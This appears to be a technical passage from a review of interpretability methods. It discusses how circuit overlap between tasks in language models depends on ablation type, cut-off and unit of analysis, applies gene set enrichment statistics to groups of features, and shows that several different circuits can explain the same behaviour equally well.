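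The size of these effects depends on the kind of ablation. The researchers patched in activations from a version of the prompt with a different answer, which pushes the model towards that answer. In the one model where they also tried replacing activations with averages or zeros, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 33% to 6–8%. Drops within a domain were still larger than drops across domains, so the division between domains still holds, but the 25.9% figure overstates how much the tasks depend on these neurons.

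The pattern of overlap between tasks is very similar across the six models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model. But the six results aren't independent, because all six models used the same prompts. Anything in the prompts that makes two tasks look alike would do so in every model.

### The same format or the same mechanism

Permuting labels tests whether overlap follows the domains, but it doesn't show why. In Han's data, seven of the nine physical tasks use the same instructions, followed by two worked examples and a scenario to label. Many of the arithmetic tasks are the same sums with more numbers or in words, and three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". Tasks like these would overlap more than others even if the model had no general system for physics, mathematics or language.

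Li and Subramani's results include a clear example of how a shared task format can increase overlap between circuits. Under RelP, the CopyColors circuit had an overlap index of 0.46 to 0.86 with the two ARC circuits, although CopyColors requires reading off a colour and the ARC tasks require knowledge of science. All three tasks are multiple-choice and use the same corruption, which reorders the answers so that the right answer stays the same but its letter changes. The scores therefore favour components that connect an answer to its letter, and may miss those involved in recalling the science.

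Han and colleagues tested in two ways whether similar prompts could explain the overlap. They clustered the tasks by text similarity, and the best of four text measures reached an adjusted Rand index of only 0.39. They also used a regression to predict neuron overlap from text similarity and from whether two tasks belong to the same domain. Domain still mattered with every text measure, but its coefficient ranged from 0.14 to 0.47 and was lowest with sentence embeddings, the measure that clustered best. Prompt similarity may therefore explain a fair part of the effect.

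The third check used GPT-2 small, which fails at most of the reasoning tasks. If the prompts alone produced the domains, the same pipeline should find them in GPT-2. It found a division between language and everything else, but little sign of separate reasoning domains. This is useful evidence that the domains are not simply an artefact of the prompts. However, GPT-2 mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a problem, so there was little behaviour for its scores to explain. A large model might also pick up a shared format that GPT-2 misses.

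Keeping the input fixed while changing the task is a more direct test. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, did this with arithmetic. In one task the model calculates 2 * 1 + 3, in another it solves the same sum written in words, and in a third it only spells the expression out. They also compared two forms of parsing, identifying which part of an expression to calculate first and finding the main word of the smallest phrase in a sentence.

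One study of EAP-IG circuits in five models reports that the type of ability explains circuit similarity better than vocabulary does. The circuits for calculation were similar whether the sum was in numerals or words, but spelling out an expression used a different circuit from calculating it. Parsing sentences and parsing expressions did not share a circuit either, despite their similar structure. This design rules out the input as the main cause of the overlap between arithmetic tasks. The study covers only two domains, so it doesn't settle whether physical and social reasoning are separate.

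### How the cut-off changes overlap

Two random circuits that each contain a share p of the network have an expected index of about

J ≈ p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The chance level rises from near 0 for small circuits to 1 when both circuits contain the whole network. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis at four cut-offs. The last column adds the chance level from this formula.

| Share of neurons kept | Same domain | Different domains | Ratio | Random neurons |
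|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

The same models look clearly modular at the top of the table and only slightly modular at the bottom. Rising chance overlap explains part of this difference, but not the fall in overlap within domains between the 0.1% and 1% cut-offs. The highest-scoring neurons seem to be the most domain-specific. At every cut-off, though, tasks in different domains share far more neurons than random sets would, so it is more accurate to call them "largely separate" than "separate".

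When Li and Subramani raised the share of neurons kept on each prompt from 10% to 30%, the average specificity gap for their EAP-IG neuron circuits fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points.

Choosing each circuit by its faithfulness, as Hanna and colleagues did, creates a different problem because the circuits then vary in size. Their circuit for subject-verb agreement contains on average 0.71% of a model's edges, while the one for recalling the colour of an object contains 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one, the pair's overlap index would be only about 0.24. Dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller circuit avoids this limit, but large circuits then score highly just because they contain more of the network. It is safer to report the overlap expected by chance for each pair's sizes and types, and to plot the result over a range of cut-offs.

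### Why the studies reach different conclusions

| Study | Unit | Circuit size | Tasks | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | Heads and MLP blocks, or neurons | Consensus of the top 10% on each prompt | 6 | Circuits for other tasks |
| Hanna and colleagues | Mainly edges | Smallest with 85% faithfulness | 10 | Random edges |
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons | Top 0.1% | 46 | Permuted domain labels |
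| Kisako and colleagues | Edges | Top 2.5%, top 5%, or 85% faithfulness | 10 | Tasks with matched inputs |

The choice of unit, such as blocks or neurons, explains the largest difference in measured overlap. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. If two tasks each relied on 90 of them chosen at random, they would share about one neuron on average, but a comparison by block would count the whole block as shared. This is why Li and Subramani found heavy overlap between unrelated tasks when they compared blocks and almost none when they compared neurons.

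Hanna and colleagues also tested neurons and found little overlap even between formal tasks. This seems to contradict Han's result for language, but Hanna's neurons are coordinates of a component's output, while Han's are the entries before the projection. Using those entries made circuits much smaller in Arora's comparison. Han also looked only at the last token, where the model is about to answer, and kept only neurons that help with the task.

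Five of Han's eight language tasks concern some form of agreement, so a high average overlap within the domain is unsurprising. Hanna's five formal tasks are more varied. Averaging the overlap scores of closely related tasks first, then comparing the averages within and between domains, would show whether Han's division holds for less similar abilities.

Comparing against random edges tests whether two circuits overlap more than expected by chance, while permuting domain labels tests whether tasks in the same domain overlap more than tasks in different domains. Nearly every pair of circuits can pass the first test even when the second detects no difference between domains. Domains can also be clearly distinct when every pair overlaps a great deal, as long as pairs within a domain overlap more.

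### Reused machinery or poor localisation

High overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks has two main explanations. The model may have general-purpose parts that many tasks use, or the circuits may be too coarse to separate parts that do different things.

Li and Subramani found some direct evidence of reuse in Llama-3.2-3B, where all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). Random groups with the same make-up would share about three blocks and almost never a head, so the overlap exceeds chance. One of the heads sends 34% of its attention to the digits in addition prompts and 47% to the names in IOI prompts, so it could be retrieving whatever the task is about. Another sends most of its attention to the beginning-of-text token, which suggests a supporting role that isn't specific to the task. These observations come from 16 prompts per task and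 show where the heads attend, but not what they do with the information.

Li and Subramani cite an earlier study by Merullo and colleagues in which a task about coloured objects used 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit. Both tasks involve picking the right item from a list in the prompt, and Hanna's circuits for them also overlapped more than most. But high overlap between related tasks is evidence of a shared method only if unrelated tasks overlap less. Otherwise the shared heads could be ones the model uses for every task.

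For the MLP blocks, poor localisation is the better-supported explanation. If the tasks used the same mechanisms inside each block, their neuron circuits should overlap too, and ablating one task's neurons should harm the other tasks about as much as it harms that one. Li and Subramani found neither. The tasks could still share a few neurons that the attribution methods miss, or directions that don't line up with single neurons.

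Researchers could test whether a shared block does the same job for two tasks by ablating only the neurons that one task relies on and measuring how much performance drops on each. If it drops equally on both, the block probably does the same job for both. If it drops on only one, the tasks rely on different neurons within the block, and editing the whole block to change one behaviour is likely to change the other as well.

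## Testing whether findings concentrate in a group when groups overlap

Shared components also complicate analyses that start from a list of findings instead of a circuit. Suppose fine-tuning (further training on new data) noticeably changes 50 of a model's features. If most of the 50 belong to one supernode or module, that group may show what the fine-tuning affected. But a group can contain some changed features by chance, or many because it shares them with another group.

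Biologists ask the same question about genes and answer it with methods called *gene set analysis*. The papers below tested these methods on genes, so applying them to neural networks relies on an analogy that holds only in part.

### Counting findings in a group

A typical experiment measures the expression of thousands of genes (roughly, how active each gene is) in two kinds of sample, such as healthy and diseased tissue. The findings are the genes whose expression differs by more than some cut-off. An *over-representation test* checks whether a set of genes contains more findings than a random set of the same size.

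In a network with 1,000 features and 50 findings, a group B with 40 members and 9 findings would give this table:

| | Findings | Other features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In B | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Outside B | 41 | 919 | 960 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A random group of 40 would contain two findings on average. Under the hypergeometric distribution, the probability of nine or more is about 0.00008.

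Biologists mostly take their gene sets from curated databases, such as the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of terms for what genes do. In *Gene set enrichment analysis*, Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005) released MSigDB, a catalogue of 1,325 gene sets. Most of its 522 functional sets came from manually curated databases of pathways, which are groups of genes whose products work together in a cell. The researchers computed another 427 sets, about a third of the catalogue, from gene expression in a large collection of tissue samples. They built each of these sets by starting from a chosen gene and adding every gene whose expression had a correlation of at least 0.85 with it (*Supporting Text*).

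Researchers therefore don't have to curate a gene set by hand, but the test requires them to define it without reference to the experiment they are analysing.

### Using the whole ranking

A cut-off discards information, because a gene just below it counts the same as one that didn't change at all. In muscle tissue from people with diabetes, genes involved in producing energy from oxygen were on average only 20% less active than normal. An over-representation test gave this set a p-value of 0.08, while Subramanian's method, *gene set enrichment analysis* (GSEA), gave 0.008.

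GSEA ranks all genes by a score r, such as the correlation between a gene's expression and the disease. It then goes down the list with a running sum that starts at zero and changes at each gene:

member of the set: + |r| / R

non-member: − 1 / (N − m)

Here R is the sum of |r| over the set's members, N the number of genes and m the size of the set. The enrichment score is the furthest the running sum gets from zero. Suppose there are six genes, and the set contains the first, with a score of 5, and the third, with a score of 3. The running sum rises to 5/8, falls by 1/4 to 3/8, rises by 3/8 to 3/4, and then returns to zero in three steps of 1/4, so the enrichment score is 3/4.

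An earlier version increased the sum by the same amount for every member, so a set clustered in the middle of the list could also get a high score. Weighting the steps by r raised one such set's p-value from 0.023 to 0.54.

To find the p-value, GSEA shuffles the labels "healthy" and "diseased" among the samples 1,000 times and recomputes the score each time. Each sample keeps all its measurements, so genes that rise and fall together still do so in the shuffled data.

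### Two null hypotheses

Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, distinguish two null hypotheses:

- **Competitive null.** The experiment affects members of the set no more often than non-members.
- **Self-contained null.** The experiment affects no member of the set.

If fine-tuning changed 5% of the features both inside and outside a group, the competitive null would be true and the self-contained null false. A self-contained test is usually better at detecting an effect, but its result may not be interesting. Goeman and Bühlmann give the example of comparing cancerous and normal tissue, where nearly every gene set might contain an affected gene. Fine-tuning probably changes most features at least slightly, so testing the competitive null is more useful for finding where its effects concentrate.

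The competitive null is also harder to test. An over-representation test treats the genes as a random sample, so its p-value describes repeating the experiment with new genes in the same patients, whereas a real repeat would measure the same genes in new patients. Goeman and Bühlmann therefore recommend self-contained tests that shuffle the patients' labels.

GSEA falls between the two types. Its score compares members with non-members, but its p-value comes from shuffling the labels, which simulates an experiment that affects no gene. A small p-value is therefore evidence against the hypothesis that no gene is affected, which could be false even if the set is no more affected than the other genes.

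### Members that change together

Over-representation tests also assume that each gene's result is independent of the others. In the extreme case, a set contains 100 genes with identical expression. If the experiment affects none of them and the cut-off for a single gene is p < 0.05, there is a 5% chance that all 100 become findings. The test then counts one chance result as 100 independent results and gives a p-value close to zero.

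Goeman and Bühlmann simulated less extreme cases with 100 sets of 100 genes. No gene was truly affected, so every significant result was a false positive.

| Correlation between genes in a set | False positives at the 5% level | False positives at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 9.7% |

The problem is worse at strict significance levels, which researchers need when they test many sets.

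Small correlations do little harm in this table, but they can ruin a test that averages signed scores. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, simulated a set of 100 genes with a correlation of only 0.05 and again no real effects. Four existing tests gave false positives 37 to 42% of the time at the 5% level. The reason is that correlation increases the variance of the average score by a factor, which *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives as

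VIF = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of members and ρ their average correlation. For m = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the variance inflation factor (VIF) is 5.95, so the true standard error is about 2.4 times what the test assumes. A result that seems to be 1.96 standard errors from zero is really only 0.8 away, and chance produces a result at least that large about 42% of the time.

The two simulations probably differ so much because Goeman and Bühlmann counted changes in either direction. A weak correlation shifts many scores slightly in the same direction, which moves their average but rarely pushes several past a cut-off together.

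Wu and Smyth's method, CAMERA, estimates ρ from the data and puts the factor into the test statistic:

T = δ / (s · √(VIF/m + 1/(N − m)))

δ is the average score of members minus that of non-members, and s is the standard deviation of the scores. In the same simulation, CAMERA had a false positive rate of 4.8%. The correction also matters for real gene sets, because in breast tumour data 96% of the curated sets had a positive average correlation, while the average over all genes was close to zero.

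The correction can also hide real effects. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* examined seven data sets in which a technical effect linked to gene length had made an irrelevant gene set look enriched. CAMERA removed the false result from all seven data sets but missed the true result in two of them.

Researchers can also fix ρ in advance. RDocumentation's *limma*, the manual for the software that contains CAMERA, recommends 0.01 as a compromise between strict error control and a ranking that biologists can interpret. But if the true correlation in a set of 100 is 0.05, assuming 0.01 would give a false positive rate of about 26% at the 5% level. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* reports tests with both values, which at least shows whether a result depends on the choice.

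### Groups that share members

Suppose the network also contains a group A with 40 members and 12 findings. A and B share 15 members, and 8 of those are findings. Both groups are strongly enriched when tested separately, but most of B's findings are among the shared members.

| Part of the network | Members | Findings | Share that are findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in A | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| Only in B | 25 | 1 | 4% |
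| In both | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| In neither | 935 | 37 | 4% |

Outside its overlap with A, B contains findings at about the same rate as the rest of the network.

Subramanian and colleagues compared cancer cells with and without a working copy of p53, a gene that helps suppress tumours. The set for the Ras signalling pathway was enriched, and the sets for two other pathways, Ngf and Igf1, just missed the threshold. For each set, the researchers looked at the *leading edge*, the members that come before the point where the running sum is furthest from zero. The leading edges had 16, 11 and 13 genes, and all three included the same four genes from another pathway, MAPK. The researchers concluded that the shared part of MAPK was a key difference between the cells, whereas the three results read separately would have suggested three separate effects.

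#### Conditional tests

A *conditional test* asks whether a group is still enriched after researchers remove the members it shares with another. Alexa, Rahnenführer and Lengauer (2006), in *Improved scoring of functional groups from gene expression data by decorrelating GO*, developed two algorithms of this kind for the Gene Ontology, where a general term contains all the genes of the more specific terms below it. Both are available in the software package topGO:

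- **Elim** starts with the most specific terms. When a term is significant, elim removes its genes from all the more general terms above it before testing those.
- **Weight** compares a term with the terms directly below it. It reduces the influence of shared genes on the less significant terms instead of removing them completely.

In a simulation, Alexa and colleagues found that these algorithms detected relevant terms better than competing methods did.

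A and B aren't in a hierarchy, so there is no set order for testing them. Testing A first and removing its members leaves B with 25 members, one finding and a p-value of 0.64. Testing B first and removing its members leaves A with 25 members, four findings where about one would be expected, and a p-value of about 0.02. Testing the more significant group first seems reasonable and would eliminate B, but it also attributes all eight shared findings to A. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because A's members are much more likely to be findings if they also belong to B.

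#### Down-weighting shared members

*Down-weighting overlapping genes improves gene set analysis* (2012) introduces PADOG, which keeps every gene but gives more weight to genes that appear in few sets:

w = 1 + √((f_max − f) / (f_max − f_min))

Here f is the number of sets that contain the gene, and f_max and f_min are the largest and smallest values of f across all genes. The most widely shared genes get a weight of 1 and the least shared get 2. A set's score is the average of the absolute values of its members' weighted scores.

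If A and B are the only groups, their shared features get a weight of 1 and the others get 2. If each finding counts as 1 and every other feature as 0, B's score falls from 4.5 to 3.1 times the chance level, and A's falls from 6 to 4.9 times. Down-weighting the shared features makes B look less enriched, but it doesn't show that the overlap accounts for nearly all of B's excess.

PADOG's developers tested it on 24 data sets about diseases that have their own pathway in KEGG, a curated database. PADOG gave the matching pathway a p-value below 0.05 in eight cases, compared with none for GSEA and three for another method, GSA. Only one of the eight remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Another drawback is that the weights depend on which sets the researcher includes. Adding a near-copy of A to the collection would lower the weight of A's members, even though A itself had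 not changed.

#### Testing groups jointly

Researchers can also put all the groups into one regression:

log odds of being a finding = α + β_A · A + β_B · B

The variables A and B are each 1 for features in that group and 0 for other features. Each coefficient estimates how the odds of being a finding differ between members and non-members of that group when membership of the other group stays the same. In the example, belonging to A multiplies the odds by about 7, and belonging to B multiplies them by about 2.8. The p-value for B is about 0.05.

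B is therefore clearly enriched in a separate test, not enriched in the conditional test, and borderline in the regression. The results differ because the conditional test excludes the shared features, while the regression attributes their enrichment partly to each group. A simple regression like this also assumes that features are independent, so correlated members can again make its p-values too small.

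The most informative description may be that the findings concentrate in the 15 shared features. But a researcher who picked those 15 after seeing the findings would need new data to test this.

### Testing many groups

A researcher who tests 200 groups should expect about ten p-values below 0.05 even with no real effects. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It works under any dependence between the groups, but it can miss real effects when the groups overlap heavily, because it counts nearly identical groups as separate tests.

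A less strict approach controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported groups that are false positives. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all M groups and finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ k · q / M

where p(k) is the k-th smallest p-value and q the false discovery rate that the researcher accepts. It then reports the first k groups. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Groups that share members tend to rise together, but competitive tests also create negative dependence, because a finding in one group makes the groups that don't contain it look less enriched by comparison. A stricter version, which works under any dependence, divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. That is about 5.9 for 200 groups.

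Shuffling the sample labels can account for how the groups actually overlap. After each shuffle, the researcher records the highest score of any group, then compares every real score with these maxima. Two near-identical groups score nearly the same in every shuffle, so including both hardly raises the threshold more than including one.

None of these corrections solves the problem with A and B. B's p-value is still 0.016 after Bonferroni's correction for 200 groups. The corrections adjust for the number of tests, but B's result is misleading because of the members it shares with A. If ten groups share one block of features, that block could make all ten significant.

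### From genes to features

For a fine-tuned model, the parts of a gene expression study correspond roughly to the following:

| Gene expression study | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Gene | Feature or other component |
| Patient | Prompt or fine-tuning run |
| Healthy or diseased | Before or after fine-tuning |
| Curated gene set | Supernode or module |

Correlation between members is a problem for groups of neural network components as it is for groups of genes, and may well be worse. Biologists often group genes by function, with correlation as a side effect, whereas researchers grouped sparse autoencoder features into lobes because they activate together, so the members of a lobe are correlated by construction. Splitting a concept across several features causes the same problem, because one change in how a model processes the word "Digital" could show up as three findings.

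The gene length problem likely has a counterpart for features. A feature that is active on many tokens provides more data, so a test can detect a smaller change in it. A group of common features could therefore seem enriched even if fine-tuning affected rare features just as much. Comparing the group with features from the same layers that have similar activation frequencies would reduce this bias.

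Researchers also have to decide what would vary if they repeated the experiment. To test whether one fine-tuned model differs from its original on a certain kind of prompt, they can treat the prompts as the sample. They run each prompt through both models, randomly swap the "before" and "after" labels within each pair of results, and recompute the scores. A significant result suggests that the difference would recur on similar prompts, but not that another fine-tuning run would produce it.

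Researchers have to repeat the training to draw conclusions about the fine-tuning method, and each run counts as one observation however many prompts they use. As with permuted task labels, having few runs limits how small the p-value can be. With four runs on the real data and four on control data, it can't be below about 0.014.

Neural network researchers lack the curated sets available in genomics. Annotators built the nearest equivalent, the supernodes published with circuit-tracer, by examining the same model. Genes keep their identity from one study to the next, whereas heads and neurons can be matched by position between a model and its fine-tuned version but not between two models trained from different random starting points.

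### Building and testing on separate data

Without curated sets, researchers usually get both the groups and the findings from the same model, and often from the same prompts, which can make the test circular. For example, if a researcher clusters features by how much fine-tuning changed them, then tests whether the changed features concentrate in a cluster, they will find that they do because the clustering used that same change to form the groups.

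A less obvious case arises when features are grouped by joint activation. Suppose 10 of 500 prompts are about medicine. Medical features are active together on those ten, so the clustering puts them in one group. If the fine-tuned model reacts to odd formatting in the same ten prompts, all the medical features may seem to have changed. The group then looks enriched, although the fine-tuning had no particular effect on medicine.

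Shuffling the labels is enough only if the researcher built the groups without using the labels. Clustering only on activations from the original model uses them, because it selects the data labeled "before". In that case, the researcher has to rebuild the groups after every shuffle.

A simpler solution is to use separate data:

1. Divide the prompts into two parts. Keep prompts from the same template or document in the same part, because near-copies would carry the same accidents into both.
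2. Build the groups on the first part, and fix their members and the test to be used.
3. Identify the changed features on the second part only.
4. Run the test, then swap the two parts and repeat.

Subramanian and colleagues similarly compared two studies of lung cancer, one from Boston and one from Michigan. They took the 100 genes most strongly associated with poor outcomes in the Boston patients and tested them as a set in the Michigan data, then did the reverse. Both sets were strongly enriched (p < 0.001), although they shared only 12 genes. Comparing the gene lists alone would have made the studies seem to disagree far more than they did.

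Splitting the prompts into two parts protects against chance patterns in the sample, but not against errors that affect both parts. If a sparse autoencoder divides one concept into ten features, it does so on every prompt, and a change in that concept will produce up to ten findings in each part. Training a second autoencoder could reveal this, but the researcher would have to match its features to those of the first.

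## When several different groups explain the behaviour equally well

Using more prompts and testing on separate data reduce errors from a limited sample, but they don't help choose between two circuits that both meet the criteria exactly, because both would still meet them on unlimited prompts. In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the available kind would single out one value for it. Similarly, a circuit is identifiable if only one candidate meets the criteria for accepting it, such as faithfulness and small size. If several do, more prompts only make a researcher more confident in whichever one the method happens to return.

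### Two pathways that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a minimal case. The input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

Suppose a model with two components, A and B, always outputs X. A circuit keeps some of the components and sets the others to 0. The output is still X if the circuit keeps A, B or both, so {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1.

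Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B does not change the model, so any other simplicity criterion can distinguish these two circuits only if it treats A and B differently.

Intervening on single components can distinguish between circuits that explain the behaviour equally well. The table compares the full model's output with the output each circuit predicts. An intervention on a component outside a circuit has no effect on that circuit.

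| Intervention | Full model | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} predicts the output correctly in every row. The table checks each circuit's predictions about interventions. For example, the circuit {A} implies that setting A to 0 will destroy the output, but it doesn't. An ordinary ablation score instead compares the full model's output with and without A. The output is X both times, so A scores zero, and so does B.

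With a third copy, C, setting components to 0 one at a time would no longer be enough to find every member. The circuit {A, B} correctly predicts that the model still works after losing any one component. The circuit's predictions fail only when someone sets C to 1 while X is 0. Switching a pathway on can therefore reveal members that the first test would miss.

The interventions don't remove the need to prefer small circuits either. If C copied the input but had no effect on the output, {A, B} and {A, B, C} would both fit every row, and only the preference for small circuits would exclude C.

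### Reporting every explanation that fits

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability needs similar statistical discipline, and it treats an explanation e as a simplified model that has to answer a chosen set of questions:

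L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the error. In the example, "what is the output for this input?" is one question and "what is the output if A is set to 1?" is another. Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer everything correctly. Researchers should state which questions they used, how well the best explanation does, how uncertain the result is, and how it compares with the same analysis on a suitable control, such as a network with random weights. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. With faithfulness alone, the right conclusion for the example would be "either pathway suffices".

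This is good advice, but the example is easy because the interventions to try are obvious. In a large network, two pathways may substitute for each other on only some prompts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding the right interventions is then an open problem.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

Researchers can check every possible circuit in a small enough network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit as a standalone network and found 85 that got every answer right.

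They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If values above 0.3 count as "on", the neuron computes OR. If only values above 0.7 count, it computes AND. The number of possible combinations multiplies with each such neuron, and the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

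Starting from the algorithm didn't narrow the explanations to one. The researchers took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could represent each intermediate step. They counted a match as perfect if copying in activations from other inputs always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total, so incompatible explanations passed a stricter test than faithfulness.

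No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the search skipped the larger circuits.

These counts exaggerate how many separate mechanisms there are. The search kept every perfect circuit, not only the minimal ones, so a circuit and a larger version of it with a harmless extra neuron count as two. XOR also has only four input combinations, so a circuit can pass easily. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so a language model, which does many tasks, may also have fewer. However, the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

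### Nearly disjoint circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They trained a mask over the edges, then trained another with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. On IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the correct name above the wrong one on every test prompt. The two circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Eight other sets of prompts gave similar pairs, with indices between 5% and 11%.

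The researchers argue that several independent mechanisms perform the task in the model at the same time, but their own results give reasons to doubt this. The two circuits share 96 edges despite the penalty, about twice as many as the roughly 46 that random circuits of these sizes would share. More importantly, removing the first circuit from the full model cuts accuracy to 46%, although nearly all of the second circuit remains. In the A-or-B model, by contrast, removing A leaves B working. In GPT-2, either the shared edges are essential or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing. The training also rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task, which would favour including any essential edges.

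Across 20 runs with the penalty, the circuits averaged about 930 edges, and all 20 shared only 11. Chen and colleagues take this small overlap as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly share no edges, and the 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy.

Three edges were enough for 86.7%. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed that head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. No edge in this circuit tells the head where to attend, so it should attend equally to every position. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more. If so, the circuit solves IOI by counting names, which is not how Wang's circuit works.

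When the researchers forbade these three edges, they couldn't find a circuit above 80% accuracy for IOI as a whole, but they found sparse, accurate circuits when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. Whether a component is indispensable can therefore depend on how broadly researchers define the task.

The similarity between circuits also depends on the criterion used to find them. With another mask-training method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an index of 0.06 when the masks were trained only for correct answers on the task, and 0.34 when they were trained to match the model's whole output distribution. The second set of circuits was larger, but chance overlap was below 1% in both sets. Requiring a circuit to account for more of the model's behaviour rules out many of the alternatives, as adding questions did in the two-pathway example.

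Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect alternative circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the evidence for an answer. Forty edges can form about 138 billion groups of 20, and many will have almost the same total. If the model scores the answer far enough above the others, these small differences don't change the prediction. Real edges interact, so the argument makes multiple circuits plausible but doesn't show how many a given model contains.

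### Backup heads and self-repair

Components A and B are active all the time. Other components, such as the eight Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit, take over only when another component fails. Researchers later described this kind of compensation more generally and called it the *hydra effect* or *self-repair*.

Suppose a head N adds 2 to the logit difference. Its backup K normally adds nothing, but adds 1.6 when N is ablated. Ablating N alone lowers the logit difference by only 0.4, and ablating K alone has no effect. Ablating both lowers it by 2. A method that ablates one component at a time would underrate N and leave out K.

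Testing combinations would solve this but soon requires a lot of compute. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and a function with eight backups may survive the loss of any three heads. Researchers can narrow the search by ablating a known member first and then rescoring everything else, which reveals the backups.

Joint ablations can also give results that are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues removed edges of their three-edge path from the full model. Accuracy stayed above 99% when they removed any one edge, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. The three edges lie on one path, so removing the first already breaks it. Although the results look like strong redundancy, a backup for that path doesn't explain why removing a second edge would do so much more damage.

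### All subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tests every subset of a small group of neurons instead of choosing which ones to test. This is feasible because twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets. The paper is a single-author preprint on models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, so its numbers are best read as pilot results.

The main study uses two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?". The answer counts as flipped if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar".

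| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Changing 12 random neurons from the same layers never flipped an answer. The selected group clearly matters, but changing only some of its 12 neurons is enough to flip the model's answer, and often two subsets with no neuron in common can each do it.

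Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident in its answer. They existed for 13 of 15 questions where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and for 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, but simple arithmetic predicts the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2.5, any six neurons flip the answer, so the group can be split into two halves that each flip it. If the lead is 3.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight out of 12 must overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, but the full group overshoots the threshold by less in the second.

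Yavuz's subsets also differ from pathways A and B. Either pathway is enough to produce the output, so a researcher has to remove both to stop it. Each of Yavuz's subsets is enough to change the answer, but two of them could be steps in the same pathway, where disrupting either step changes the answer.

An earlier study in the same paper shows how zeroing a group of neurons can mislead about what the group does. Qwen3-0.6B answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The neurons supply a roughly constant signal that the model relies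 on, and there is no sign that they carry information about particular capitals.

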